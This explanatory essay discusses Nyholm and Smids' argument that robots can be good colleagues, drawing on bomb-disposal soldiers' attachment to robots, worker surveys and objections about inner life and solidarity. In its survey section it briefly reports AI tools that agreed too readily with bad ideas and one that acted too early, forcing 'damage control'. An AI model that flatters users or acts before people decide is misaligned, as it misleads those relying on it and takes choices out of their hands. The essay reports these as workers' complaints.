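# "Can a Robot Be a Good Colleague?": Nyholm and Smids' paper and the debate about it

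## What the paper asks and why

In *Can a Robot Be a Good Colleague?*, a paper in the ethics of technology, the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids (2020) argue that the answer is largely yes. In their view, being a good colleague has many parts, and a robot can behave in many of the ways people typically expect of a good colleague. They also argue that a robot can more easily be a good colleague than a good friend or romantic partner, because people care more about the thoughts and feelings of friends and lovers than about those of colleagues.

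The paper appeared in *Science and Engineering Ethics* (volume 26, issue 4, pages 2169–2188). Nyholm has been Professor of Ethics of Artificial Intelligence at LMU Munich since 2023, according to the university's profile page, *Prof. Dr. Sven Nyholm*. He is now also a co-editor of the journal. Nyholm and two organisational psychologists ran a Dutch project on workplace robots and their effects on well-being and meaningful work, and Smids was a postdoctoral researcher on it.

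A robot, in this discussion, is an embodied machine that senses its surroundings and acts in them with some independence. The word comes from a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. *Social Robots and Society*, a chapter that Nyholm co-wrote, points out that many people still picture something silvery when they hear it. The robots that people work with, such as those that fetch goods in warehouses, lift patients or inspect bombs, mostly look like equipment. Software without a body falls outside the paper's question. Bieber and Unruh (2025), in *The Potential and Limitations of Artificial Colleagues*, use the wider term "artificial colleague" for any AI-based agent, with or without a body, that works among human workers and interacts with them. Their term includes a chatbot that helps an employee reason through a problem, which would not count as a robot here.

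Nyholm and Smids make their main claim about the behavioural level, meaning what an observer can see someone or something do. This leaves aside inner life, meaning any subjective experience behind the behaviour, including sensations and emotions. A nurse who greets the next shift kindly after a bad night has behaved well towards her colleagues, whether she felt any warmth or was only being polite. Behaviour and inner life usually come together in people, but one can accept that a robot behaves like a good colleague and still doubt that it has an inner life.

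### Medals and funerals for robots

Nyholm and Smids give two reasons for asking their question. One is that some people already treat the robots they work with as valuable colleagues, and it is worth asking whether these people are mistaken. The paper's abstract gives the example of soldiers who honor "fallen" robots with military funerals and medals.

The best-known story of this kind is about Boomer, a bomb-disposal robot in Iraq. According to Gorvett (2018) in the BBC article *How humans bond with robot colleagues*, soldiers at Taji, a base north of Baghdad, held a funeral for Boomer in 2013 after an explosion destroyed it. They gave it a 21-gun salute and awarded it a Bronze Star and a Purple Heart, the American medal for those wounded or killed in action. Boomer was a MARCbot, a remote-controlled machine that looks like a toy truck with a camera on a long neck and costs about $19,000.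 In *Requiem for a War Robot*, the anthropologist Roberto González (2022) also describes an open grave, a bugler playing "Taps" and a temperature of 114 degrees Fahrenheit.

The evidence for all this is thin. It traces back to a discussion among veterans on Reddit in September 2013, where Boomer and the robot with the funeral were two different machines. Slate's *Are Soldiers Too Emotionally Attached to Military Robots?* (2013) described the exchange two days later. One veteran mourned a robot called Boomer and blamed its loss on the Mahdi Army, an Iraqi militia. Another offered condolences and described a different robot's burial. Schroeder's *Soldiers on Reddit talk about relationships with their robots* quotes the second comment. Its writer attributes the medals and the burial at Taji to "some of the grunts I worked with", doesn't name the robot or date the event, and adds that some people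 were upset about it.

Later writers merged the two robots into one. They date the funeral to the year of the Reddit discussion, and University of Washington Magazine's *Soldiers, robots share a bond, researcher says* misplaces Taji in Tajikistan. Neither Gorvett nor González names a witness to the burial or cites a record of the medals. The famous version therefore rests on one anonymous, apparently second-hand comment about a robot other than Boomer.

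Some soldiers probably did hold something like a funeral for a robot, and more than once. Reports of robot funerals are older than the Reddit thread. *Robots, Psychology, and War* (2009), a post on an engineering forum, quotes an article in which P. W. Singer, who had written a book on battlefield robotics, described teams that had given their robots promotions, Purple Hearts and even a military funeral. Two years earlier, the journalist Joel Garreau had reported in The Washington Post that soldiers named their robots and gave them medals. A Utrecht University blog retells a scene from his article in which a colonel stops the test of a burned and crippled machine, calling the test "inhumane". It is much harder to know whether the soldiers who held funerals were solemn, joking or a bit of both.

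Civilians do similar but milder things. Gorvett reports that in January 2017, staff at the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation threw a retirement party, with cake, balloons and a leaving card, for five mail robots that had travelled the corridors for 25 years. A scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles told Gorvett that she had turned down a human lab assistant in favour of Zelda, a machine that photographed fish embryos, partly because she was less likely to argue with the machine.

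### What bomb-disposal crews said about their robots

A doctoral study at the University of Washington provides better evidence than the anecdotes. For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 current and former members of American bomb-disposal teams, 22 men and one woman, aged 22 to 49. They had served for 13 years on average, most of them in the Army, and all had training and field experience with remote-controlled robots. Carpenter recruited most of them through other participants and spoke to nine in person and 14 over Skype. Each completed a short questionnaire, then talked for about 40 minutes about the work, the team and the robots. Carpenter and a second researcher coded the transcripts separately and compared their readings, and two serving bomb-disposal specialists checked the findings.

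On the questionnaire, every participant defined a robot as a tool, a device, a machine or something mechanical. In conversation, many also described robots in more personal terms. One sergeant talked to his team's robot while operating it ("C'mon honey") and called the robots "part of the family, almost". Another named his robot Fido and looked after it as he looked after his team members. A third said that robots "almost become like a team member", and described a friend whose robot blew up during an operation. By the next day, someone had put up a sign in front of the remains asking the operator by name why he had killed it. Describing the loss of a robot, a Navy team leader expressed anger at losing a capability, then relief that the bomb had not hit a person, and finally sympathy for the robot ("Poor little fella").

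The attachment described in these remarks seems limited. The man who compared robots to team members also said that losing one came nowhere close to seeing a friend wounded. The sergeant who coaxed his robot said he would not really miss a particular machine, since the unit had spares, though he would be sorry to have to learn the quirks of a new one. A third soldier said the teams used robots "because they're expendable". Carpenter reports that operators said danger to a robot did not affect their decisions. Some felt mainly irritation, because robots lost their radio link, spun in circles or ran out of battery. One participant said that if his team felt anything towards its robot, it was "anger and frustration". González describes a Marine unit so fed up with its robot that it deliberately drove it onto a bomb.

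Carpenter also asked what kind of relationship this was, and her answer makes the study weak evidence that soldiers see robots as colleagues. The participants said that good cooperation among themselves involved trust, constant talk about each step of a mission, frank criticism afterwards, and a sense of being family. They rarely described their work with robots in those terms. Carpenter found little evidence that they had the same emotions or expectations towards robots as towards a human friend or colleague. When they did treat a robot as something like a teammate, they did so with humour. More often they saw the robot as a mascot, a pet, or an extension of the operator. One said, "It's just an extension of my hands," and others thought they could tell who was at the controls from the way a robot moved. An extension of the operator is hard to regard as a colleague, because a colleague has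 to be someone else. The description also suggests that these robots, which depend on a person's steering, are borderline cases of robots that act with some independence.

The Christian Science Monitor's *For a fallen robot, a 21-gun salute* introduced the research as suggesting that soldiers treat robots much like their fellow soldiers, which is close to the opposite of what Carpenter wrote about teamwork. Carpenter did worry publicly that attachment to robots would influence decisions in the field, although her participants denied that it had. Their denials are not conclusive, because she could not watch the teams at work and a soldier has good reason to tell an interviewer that fondness for a machine never made him hesitate. The sample was also small and not random, so it cannot show how common these attitudes are.

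This may be enough for Nyholm and Smids, who need only the premise that some people treat robots as if they were valuable colleagues. A few of Carpenter's participants came close to doing so. The participants did not believe that the robot was alive or had feelings, and they said so. If a soldier who pins a medal on such a machine is making a mistake, it may therefore be giving the machine a kind of regard that is fitting only for something else, rather than holding a false belief about what the machine is. To decide whether this is a mistake, one has to know what a colleague must be like to deserve that regard.

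The habit is not universal, either. *Feeling with a robot* describes an experiment in which participants worked through a task with a robot that displayed each step. Participants saw the robot as a tool, even when it looked humanlike or was described as humanlike. The researchers had expected both the appearance and the description to lead people to see it as a team member. They attribute the result mainly to the technical setting and the robot's monotonous role, and they remark that being part of a team takes more than doing the task.

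### Good colleagues and meaningful work

The other reason for asking is that, as Nyholm and Smids note, having good colleagues is widely regarded as a key part of meaningful work. Work is meaningful when it is worth doing for the worker beyond its pay, for example because of its purpose, the skills it calls for or the relationships it brings. Almost all of Carpenter's participants spoke of a brotherhood or a family among bomb-disposal specialists, and valued it as part of the job. Philosophers had paid little attention to relationships between colleagues, given how much of their lives people spend at work. Betzler and Löschke (2021), in *Collegial Relationships*, call these relationships among the most prevalent that people have and trace their potential value to the solidarity and recognition that colleagues can give each other.

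Robots matter to this question because they can replace human colleagues. Suppose a warehouse replaces four members of a five-person team with robots. The remaining worker keeps her wages and may have an easier day, but she has lost four colleagues. If robots cannot be colleagues in any sense that matters, her work has lost one of the things that made it worth doing. The loss is smaller if they can, but how much smaller depends on what a good colleague contributes. Nyholm and Smids also wrote a companion paper with the psychologist Hannah Berkers on the wider question of whether robots threaten meaningful work or create opportunities for it.

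### A conceptual argument

According to Pär Segerdahl's summary on The Ethics Blog (2020), Nyholm and Smids take a conceptual approach: they propose criteria for being a good colleague and then ask whether robots can meet them. They did not run an experiment or a survey. Critics can dispute either step of the argument. They may say that the criteria are wrong, for instance because they omit something essential to being a good colleague, and no fact about robots will settle that dispute. Or they may accept the criteria but deny that robots meet them, in which case the answer depends heavily on what machines can do, which changes from year to year. Segerdahl reports that Nyholm and Smids thought many robots already met several of the criteria in 2020 and that later ones would do better.

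Nyholm and Smids ask whether robots can be good colleagues, which is a different question from whether people treat them as colleagues. The second question can be answered by interviewing and watching people, as Carpenter set out to do. But the answer wouldn't settle the first question. People who hold funerals for robots might be mistaken about them, and a robot might do everything one could ask of a colleague while the people around it still regarded it as a tool.

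Whether workplaces should bring in robots is a separate question. Bieber and Unruh, who reject the claim that robots can be good colleagues, think policy should not depend mainly on that claim. They want policymakers to ask first whether the machines harm relationships among the human staff. A bomb-disposal team, for example, has an excellent reason to use a robot that nobody on the team would call a colleague, because otherwise a person in a protective suit has to walk up to the bomb. A care home might have good reason to turn down a robot that was pleasant and reliable to work with, if it meant that a night nurse would no longer have another person to talk to.

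## The criteria for a good colleague and how a robot meets them

Someone can be a colleague without being a good one, so it helps to ask first whether a robot is a colleague at all. Betzler and Löschke define colleagues by three features that two people can share, which are the content or domain of their work, an institution or common purpose, and a status or level of responsibility. Sharing any two is usually enough. A mathematics professor and a philosophy professor at the same university are colleagues, although they teach different subjects. Two chief executives in different industries are not colleagues, because they share only their level of responsibility. A chief executive and a janitor at the same firm share only an employer, so they probably aren't colleagues either, though Betzler and Löschke admit that the word is somewhat indeterminate.

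A robot that fetches goods in a warehouse alongside human pickers does the same work as they do and serves the same purpose, which is to ship orders. It doesn't share their responsibility, since nobody would hold it to account for a lost parcel, but two of the three features should be enough. However, a conveyor belt also meets the definition, because it too moves goods for the same firm. Betzler and Löschke wrote their definition for pairs of people, and they describe colleagues as peers who have at least some basic status in common and treat each other as rough equals. This description requires some shared status, which the definition makes optional, so a robot that its owner can switch off or sell might satisfy the definition but hardly fits the description.

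Ugar (2023), who writes about workplaces in sub-Saharan Africa, accepts the definition in *Rethinking Remote Work, Automated Technologies, Meaningful Work and the Future of Work* and concludes that robots cannot be colleagues in this sense. Ugar argues from solidarity and recognition rather than by checking the three features. A robot can cover for a worker who is ill, for example, but the worker can never return the favour, because the robot has no interests. This is a reason to doubt that the robot is a good colleague, but a weaker reason to deny that it is a colleague at all, because on Betzler and Löschke's account two people can be colleagues without having met or done each other favours. The definition doesn't settle whether robots can be colleagues, and the case for them has to rest on how well they do what good colleagues do.

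### The list of criteria

Segerdahl's paraphrase of the list on The Ethics Blog contains nine criteria, if adapting to others and sharing their values count as two. Nyholm and Smids do not present their list as complete. Segerdahl compares it to a job advertisement, which also lists behaviour the applicant should be able to show, and thinks robot developers could easily turn the criteria into specifications.

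A good colleague works well with others to achieve goals, which means doing their share of the work at the right moment and in a form that others can use. Bieber and Unruh cite the paper for the point that working with such machines can make people more effective. This is true, but it isn't enough to make a robot a good colleague, since a faster photocopier also makes an office more effective. To behave like a colleague, a robot would have to fit its actions to other people's, for instance by holding out a part when a mechanic has a hand free.

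A good colleague can also chat and help keep work pleasant. Nyholm and Smids think robots can have enjoyable conversations with the people around them. Conversational software has made this much more plausible since 2020, but many robots at work still lack it. Retzer and Niessen (2026), in *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, point out that common serving robots in restaurants have none of the social skills the workers they interviewed hoped for.

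A robot that talks or sets the pace of work can fail the criterion of treating others with respect and not bullying them, though the criterion looks trivial for a machine that cannot address anyone. The article *Technology, Megatrends and Work* cites reports of robots mistreating people at work and warns that care robots can insult, threaten or exclude the people they look after. Presumably the robot means nothing by an insult, but a defender of robot colleagues cannot use this as an excuse while counting politeness without goodwill in the robot's favour.

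Robots probably do best at giving support when someone needs it, because employers buy them to lift, carry and go into dangerous places. Ugar writes that Nyholm and Smids argue that robots can already support people in different ways with current designs, and that better learning abilities would improve their performance. The hard part is timing, because a good colleague often notices that someone is struggling before that person asks for help.

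Learning and developing with others is a separate criterion on the list. According to Bieber and Unruh, the paper suggests that designers could make robots self-learning, so that they build long-term relationships with people and come across as "reliable and trustworthy". A robot that remembers how a particular nurse likes to turn a patient, and then does it that way, would meet at least part of this criterion. A software update from the manufacturer may improve the robot just as much, but the robot would not have developed with anyone on the ward.

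Good colleagues are also consistently at work and reliable. Robots never call in sick or leave for a better job, but they do break down, as the bomb-disposal operators in Carpenter's research complained. A robot can therefore have excellent attendance and still be only moderately reliable.

To adapt to how others are doing, a robot would have to detect that a co-worker is tired or upset and change what it does, perhaps by slowing down or saving a question for later. But *Technology, Megatrends and Work* mentions workers who speak of "running" all the time to keep up with their robot co-workers. An employer could set a slower pace, but then the employer would be adapting to the workers, not the robot.

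Shared work-related values, such as safety or care for patients, are harder to observe. At the behavioural level, someone shares a value if they act on it consistently, even when it is inconvenient, so a robot that stops whenever a hand comes near its blade acts as a safety-minded colleague would. This comparison slightly undervalues the human, who could have kept the line running but chose to stop it.

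Finally, a good colleague may do some socialising. Nyholm and Smids concede that this seems "trickier" for robots, which cannot share a lunch and would seem out of place at a colleague's leaving party. But even Bieber and Unruh do not count this against robots, since people can be friends at work without ever meeting outside it. Many people would also consider someone a good co-worker even if they always went straight home after work.

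### Two machines marked against the list

Applying the list to two particular machines makes its implications easier to see. One is a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot of the kind that soldiers named Boomer. The other is an artificial colleague with no body, a conversational software agent in an office in 2026. The marks are illustrative and do not come from Nyholm and Smids, and reasonable people could change several of them.

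| Criterion | Bomb-disposal robot | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Works well with others towards goals | Partly met: does its part only while someone steers it | Met: carries out tasks and responds to corrections |
| Converses and keeps work pleasant | Not met: has no conversation | Met: talks fluently and patiently |
| Treats others with respect | Partly met: does not bully, but shows no respect either | Met: is polite in ordinary use |
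| Gives support | Met: goes to the bomb in a person's place | Met: finds information, checks work, reassures |
| Learns and develops with others | Not met: stays as it is | Partly met: uses what people tell it, but loses track in long projects |
| Is reliably present | Partly met: loses its radio link or runs out of battery | Partly met: is always available, but its output is uneven |
| Adapts to how others are doing | Not met: detects nothing about them | Partly met: responds to what people write, misses what they leave unsaid |
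| Shares work-related values | Not met: the operator makes the choices | Partly met: can apply the team's standards, but may agree with a bad idea |
| Socialises a little | Not met | Not met |
| Total | 1 met, 3 partly met, 5 not met | 4 met, 4 partly met, 1 not met |

The agent's marks draw on *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026), a study of employees at Microsoft. One interviewee valued a language model for being "always there when you need it", and another liked that it was never in a bad mood. A third was frustrated that its work, unlike a human colleague's, had no minimum quality. Others described a tool that forgot a project's original patterns as the work grew, and one that agreed too readily with bad ideas. One employee found it "rude and aggressive" when an AI remarked that they had been working on the same project for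 a long time and asked whether they wanted to try something else. A considerate colleague might have made the same suggestion at a better moment, so this case could justify lowering the agent's marks for both respect and adapting to others.

The bomb-disposal robot gets most of its low marks because a person controls it remotely. Retzer and Niessen note that whether a robot is equipment to operate or a co-worker to cooperate with depends partly on how far it can act without external control. Even the bomb-disposal robot's credit for working with others arguably belongs to its operator.

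With one point for each criterion met and half a point for each partly met, the robot scores 2.5 out of 9 and the agent 6. This ranking would be absurd on a bomb-disposal team. The team most needs something that can approach the bomb, and office software cannot do that, so the agent's mark for support would fall to "not met" and its score to 5. That is still twice the robot's score if all the criteria count equally. But if support counts *w* times as much as any other criterion, the robot scores *w* + 1.5 and the agent stays at 5, so the robot is ahead when *w* is greater than 3.5. People who might otherwise have to approach the bomb themselves would surely set *w* higher than that.

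Some criteria can't be traded off against others. Being reliable and good at conversation doesn't make up for bullying people. Respect is closer to a requirement for everyone than to a bonus like socialising. So even if robots can meet many of the criteria, as Nyholm and Smids claim, a particular robot could still be a good or bad colleague, depending on which criteria it meets and where it works.

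### Whether people can collaborate with a machine

The agent was rated as fully meeting the criterion of working with others towards goals, but some critics would say that no machine deserves that rating. In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson object to using the words "collaboration" and "co-worker" for interactions between people and AI systems. They argue that collaborators must have similar status, or at least behave as if they do, and must be capable of comparable forms of intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility. Current AI systems do not fit this description. A machine may have considerable freedom over the means it uses, but at least one human always chooses its ends. That person, often acting for the employer, may have different aims from the worker beside the machine.

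If working together towards goals means collaboration in this sense, both machines fail the criterion, and better performance would not change that. This would seriously weaken the paper's argument, because working together is close to the core of what colleagues do. Something that chatted pleasantly and offered help without working with anyone would be more like a friendly neighbour than a colleague.

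A defender of the paper can reply that human colleagues rarely choose their goals either. Soldiers clear a road because an officer has ordered it, and warehouse pickers have no say in what customers buy, yet they still collaborate. So colleagues must pursue goals together, but they need not set them together. I think this reply is right, but a picker, unlike a robot, has accepted the employer's goal for their own reasons, can argue about it, and can leave. Bieber and Unruh likewise observe that artificial colleagues cannot decide to quit or change careers.

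The words "behave as if they were" suggest a behavioural test, which gives the defender another argument. A machine might question a goal, bargain over its share of the work and take back a task it had done badly. It would then behave quite like a partner of similar status. Responsibility is harder to establish through behaviour, because somebody else has to bear the consequences of a machine's error even if the machine apologises.

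A weaker version of the criterion survives, under which a machine works well with people if it contributes effectively, and in coordination with them, to a goal that a person has set. Even Bieber and Unruh, who agree that humans determine the overarching goals of these systems, accept that people may be able to attain shared achievements with them, and think this is where artificial colleagues have the most potential. The agent still meets this weaker criterion, and the remote-controlled robot still half meets it.

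### What workers want from machines

Two studies from 2026 let us compare the criteria with what workers say. Choudhuri and colleagues first interviewed 22 Microsoft employees about great human co-workers and great AI tools, and compiled a list of 75 qualities from their answers. They then surveyed 1,534 employees in July and August 2026. Of these, 732 rated how important the qualities were in a human co-worker, and 802 rated how important they were in an AI. Each person rated about half the list. The survey suits an argument about behaviour because the researchers worded every quality as something observable, such as "acts with your interests at heart" rather than "feels concern for you".

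Much of Nyholm and Smids' list reappears in the results. Respondents ranked reliability, respect, continuous learning and solving problems together relatively high for both humans and AI. But they wanted 18 of the 75 qualities more strongly from a human and 19 more strongly from an AI. The qualities they wanted more from an AI included knowing its field, admitting uncertainty and not telling people what they want to hear.

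Respondents disagreed about 17 qualities in AI, with clearly more than a tenth rating each one as unimportant or even harmful. Ten of these concerned warmth and recognition, including empathy, caring and friendliness, and six concerned cooperation, such as taking the initiative or managing conflict. One respondent had to do "damage control" after an AI acted too early, and another worried that artificial warmth "blurs the lines" between real care and a substitute. For these workers, a machine might become a worse colleague by getting better at keeping work pleasant or responding to people's moods. The list of criteria does not allow for this, because it treats such behaviour as welcome from any colleague, human or machine.

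The remaining disputed quality, taking genuine ownership of the work, is more damaging to the case for robots. It belonged to a group of qualities, including backing the team and sharing credit, that respondents rated on average 4.29 out of 5 in importance for human co-workers and 3.82 for AI. In 59 per cent of their explanations about AI and these more human qualities, respondents said that accountability had to stay with people. Segerdahl's version of the list has no such criterion, unless one stretches reliability to cover it. Nyholm and Smids could add one, since their list is open, but workers value ownership highly in each other and many of them do not think a machine can provide it.

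The survey's findings on warmth support the paper more. Respondents ranked caring for people and bringing them together relatively low even for human co-workers, which fits the view that people demand less of colleagues than of friends. But the survey covered a single company that sells AI, where about one in ten of those invited replied and most respondents used AI several times a day. On average, they rated how far working with AI had felt like working with a co-worker at 3.6 out of 5, between "somewhat" and "quite a bit", and workers elsewhere may well give lower ratings.

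In 2024, Retzer and Niessen interviewed 20 German-speaking workers about robots with bodies. Ten worked in care, five in hospitality and five in prototype manufacturing. None had relevant experience of working with robots, so their answers show what people imagine they would want. Most expected a robot to perceive people's needs and feelings, and they wanted to be able to talk to it. Some in hospitality and care also hoped for emotional support, such as a kind word for a sad co-worker, but nobody in manufacturing asked for that. Workers did not expect a robot to settle conflicts or negotiate in any of the three industries.

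They disagreed most about how much a robot should decide for itself. A care worker wanted to give it one order at a time and hear a report before giving the next, while someone in manufacturing said, "The more autonomous, the better." But most were happy for the robot to carry out a task on its own once a person had chosen it. This is close to the weaker version of working together, in which people set the goal and the robot works out how to reach it. One hospitality worker wanted the robot to know that they were "doing this together" and not competing. Care workers also raised the right to refuse to work with the robot, which employees seldom have with a human colleague.

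## Whether a colleague needs an inner life

The Microsoft employee who worried about artificial warmth had a point only if something besides behaviour matters in a colleague. Nyholm and Smids can accept that something does. Their comparison with friends and lovers runs like this:

1. Friends and lovers matter to people largely for what they think and feel.
2. Colleagues matter to people more for what they do at work.
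3. A robot can supply the right behaviour, but as far as anyone knows it has no inner life.
4. It is therefore easier for a robot to be a good colleague than to be a good friend or lover.

Ordinary expectations support the contrast between friends and colleagues. Betzler and Löschke describe Anna, whose boyfriend has just left her, and her friend Amy, who spends many evenings comforting her. People don't generally expect this of a colleague. If Anna learned that Amy had felt nothing while comforting her, she would doubt that they had ever been friends. But a colleague who covers a shift merely out of habit still does what is expected of a colleague.

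Segerdahl gives another example on The Ethics Blog. A grocery store manager advertised for someone who "likes people", with the quotation marks in the original. Segerdahl thinks the manager wanted the greeting, the nod and the smile, whatever lay behind them, and that this is normal, because being a professional means being able to play a role. But the smile was for the customers, and a coworker who spends eight hours a day next to the new cashier may care more than the manager does about whether the cashier really likes people.

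Even if every step of the argument is correct, showing that the standard for a good colleague is easier to meet than the standard for a good friend does not show that a robot can meet it. Suppose that inner life makes up 70 per cent of what it takes to be an ideal friend and 30 per cent of what it takes to be an ideal colleague. A robot that behaved perfectly but had no inner life would get 30 per cent of the way to the ideal friend and 70 per cent of the way to the ideal colleague. Whether 70 per cent is enough to make a good colleague depends on where one sets the threshold, which the comparison does not establish.

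To reach the stronger claim, Nyholm and Smids need two more premises. One is that the criteria robots can meet are enough for being a good colleague, since a robot could meet many criteria and still fall short. The other is that a good colleague does not need even a minimal inner life. If one were required, better behaviour could not make up for its absence.

### Danaher's case for robot friends

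The philosopher John Danaher thinks robots can also be friends, which would make the case for robot colleagues much easier. *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (Danaher, 2019) argues that this is possible even for the most demanding kind of friendship, which philosophers trace to Aristotle. In an earlier essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher says such friends must share values and interests, present themselves honestly, stand on an equal footing, and spend time together in varied circumstances.

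Sharing values seems to require a mind. Danaher replies that people cannot look into the minds of their human friends either: "All we ever have to go on is their performance." He argues that if a human friend's consistent behaviour is good enough evidence of shared values, demanding more of a robot would be arbitrary. He conceded in the essay that robots did not yet perform well enough.

Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, calls the general idea ethical behaviourism and applies it to moral status, meaning whether there are moral limits on how one may treat something. He argues that if a robot consistently behaves much like a being that has moral status, people should grant the robot the same status. In his view, behaviour, in which he includes observable brain activity, is the only evidence anyone can use. He would therefore treat a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being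 that acts like a person but experiences nothing, exactly as he would a person. He does not deny that inner lives exist, or even that they ultimately give a being its moral status.

Nyholm replied in his 2020 book *Humans and Robots*. As Bieber and Unruh quote him, people value their friends as friends largely because of the attitudes and mental features behind what they do. Friends' behavior is evidence of those attitudes and features, but people care about the attitudes and features themselves. Similarly, a bank statement may be the only evidence someone has of their savings, but they would be upset to learn that the money did not exist.

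Danaher can agree that people want the savings and still ask why they trust one statement and not another that looks the same. Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, answers that people attribute minds to others because a mind best explains what they do. When a dog screams and shrinks away from someone who has hit it, pain is the best explanation. Smids argues that when a robot dog does the same, one should also consider how its designers built it and what they intended. If a company builds a robot to say "well done" at the end of a shift, the company's plans explain the remark, so there is no need to suppose that the robot admires anyone.

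Bieber and Unruh add that people would rightly be upset to discover that their friends were actors, as in the film *The Truman Show*. This example is weaker than it looks, because actors behave differently when they go home, so a behaviourist can say that their behaviour was never consistent. A robot, however, may always behave the same way. Smids' point about design is a better reply because it applies even to such a robot.

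Nyholm's reply also counts against robot colleagues, but less strongly. Suppose a nurse learns that a colleague who has always been kind and helpful feels nothing for her and regards kindness as part of the job. The nurse might be a little hurt, but she could still truthfully call her a good colleague. If she learned that the colleague despised her, she would probably take it back. So people can tolerate indifference in a colleague more easily than contempt, and a robot without an inner life feels no contempt.

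However, the indifferent nurse still has an inner life. She knows what a night shift feels like at four in the morning, and she can choose to be kind when she would rather sit down. A robot lacks this inner life as well as affection. The example therefore shows only that a colleague doesn't need affection, and leaves open whether a colleague needs an inner life.

### Six goods that colleagues can give each other

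Bieber and Unruh base their objection on what people get out of relationships with colleagues, rather than on a list of desirable behaviour. They discuss six collegial goods that individual workers can enjoy, taking solidarity and recognition from Betzler and Löschke, and emotional support and appreciation from the philosopher Mlonyeni, and adding shared experience and shared achievement themselves. They argue that machines fall short because machines have no inner life, do not choose their own long-term goals, and lack equal moral and political standing, with consequences that differ from good to good.

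**Solidarity** is help that one colleague gives another because of what they have in common. In one of Betzler and Löschke's examples, Bertha covers Albert's shift so that he can take his sick child to hospital. In another, a man at a trade fair lends his notebook to a competitor who has forgotten his own, because he knows how awkward it is to give a presentation without one. A machine could cover the shift, but Bieber and Unruh argue that solidarity involves putting one's own interests aside for someone else's, and a machine has no interests of its own to put aside.

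Bieber and Unruh require only that the helper could have had something to lose, which answers the possible objection that much of the help between colleagues involves almost no sacrifice. The man at the trade fair may not need his notebook that afternoon, but it is his, and he might have needed it. Still, Albert's child gets to hospital whether a person or a machine covers the shift, but with a machine Albert misses knowing that someone took his problem as her own.

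Recognition means acknowledging a colleague's skill and effort, and also understanding what the work is like for them. Betzler and Löschke give the example of Doris, a philosopher whose paper a journal has rejected after several rounds of revision. Her husband knows about her disappointment because she has told him, while her colleague Christine understands why she is disappointed, having probably had papers rejected herself. The example is awkward for Nyholm and Smids because Christine's experience gives her sympathy its special value, even though she is less intimate with Doris than the husband is. A colleague's inner life may matter a great deal, even if it matters in fewer areas than a spouse's does.

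Bieber and Unruh point out that tasks which are easy for people are often hard for machines, and the reverse, so a machine has no first-hand sense of what people find hard. They allow that it could infer from data how a worker feels and how exceptional a result is. This seems enough for part of recognition, because judging that a weld is excellent doesn't obviously require having struggled to make one. It is not enough for the understanding that Christine offers, because a machine has never had a paper rejected. Standing also matters, since praise from an equal is worth having partly because she was free to withhold it, while an employer can set a machine to praise everybody.

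**Emotional support and appreciation** belong to what Mlonyeni calls collegial friendship. A collegial friend listens to complaints about work and cares about the person complaining, including their history and oddities. Appreciating someone in this sense means valuing them as that particular person, not just as someone who does a job. A machine can remember the history and respond to the oddities, but Bieber and Unruh think this falls short because part of the value lies in knowing that the other person has feelings about what one tells them. They remark that sniffer dogs do better than machines here, since a dog's experience of life, though very different from ours, is closer to it than anything a machine has.

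They are probably right about both goods, but neither weakens the paper's argument much. Nyholm and Smids already say that friendship is harder for robots, and collegial friendship is a kind of friendship. Many good colleagues never offer it. Betzler and Löschke even suggest that friendship can make someone a worse colleague in one respect, because a friend's praise may reflect fondness more than professional standards.

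**Shared experience** comes from going through a piece of work together. Bieber and Unruh describe florists who puzzle over a colour scheme, argue about which flowers suit a wedding venue, and share the project's ups and downs. A machine could propose a better colour scheme than the florists, but it would not be nervous on the morning of the wedding, and any nervousness it showed would be simulated. Bieber and Unruh consider the reply that a feeling of camaraderie might be enough even if it rested on an illusion. They say the question would then be empirical, and cite research in which people found work with other people more meaningful and motivating.

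Machines do best at **shared achievement**. Bieber and Unruh borrow a definition of an achievement as something valuable that agents bring about through competence and not mere luck. A finished house is valuable whether or not everyone who built it was proud of it. Working with a machine can make larger projects possible. Part of the value also lies in the difficulty of working together. A machine that is always helpful removes the challenge of dealing with moody colleagues, but learning to work with it well may be a new challenge.

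It is still unclear whether the achievement is shared. If the machine is not an agent in the full sense, the house is the builders' achievement, and the machine was very good equipment. Bieber and Unruh do not pursue this question, and it makes little practical difference to the builders, who have a house to be proud of either way. But it does mean that shared achievement is a plausible good of working with a machine partly because it requires so little of the machine.

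Of the six, then, solidarity and recognition are the real problems for the paper's argument. They are central to being a colleague rather than a friend, and a machine can give only the useful part of each. That part still has value, because a worker whose colleagues cover her shift and catch her mistakes has a better day than one whose colleagues only sympathise.

### If machines had inner lives

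Bieber and Unruh admit that they cannot prove that machines have no emotions, but add that nobody can prove this about rocks or paintings either. The comparison is a little hasty, since some machines talk about having feelings, which needs an explanation, and rocks do not. Smids' approach gives a better reason for doubt, because the way people design and build a machine may explain such talk even if the machine has no feelings.

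Bieber and Unruh's objection depends on machines' present limitations, so they also consider future machines that have feelings and set their own goals. Such machines could truly sympathise and make sacrifices, but Bieber and Unruh expect them not to provide every good in full, because their inner lives would be so different from ours. The machines might sense radiation but not taste or smell anything, have no body or several at once, and never run out of attention. Their needs might be just as strange, which would limit shared experience and reciprocity.

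This answer is only partly right. Betzler and Löschke trace solidarity and recognition to what colleagues have in common at work, not to similar lives in general. The man at the trade fair needed to know what it is like to give a presentation, but he didn't need to taste food the same way his competitor did. A machine that dreaded failure and had failed before might understand Doris quite well. Bieber and Unruh's own remark about sniffer dogs fits this view, because they think dogs can give some emotional support despite being radically different from people.

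Differences between a machine's inner life and a person's would matter where they affect the work. A machine that never tired could not know what makes the last hour of a night shift hard, so its recognition of the nurse who got through it would lack something. But human colleagues don't provide each other with every good in full either. For machines with inner lives, the objection would concern a difference of degree rather than a fixed limit, and some of them might be better colleagues than some people. Machines and their human colleagues could still have unequal standing. A machine with interests of its own could make a sacrifice for a colleague, but its owner could also force it to make one, and people would then have to ask what they owed the machine.

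### How Nyholm's position moved

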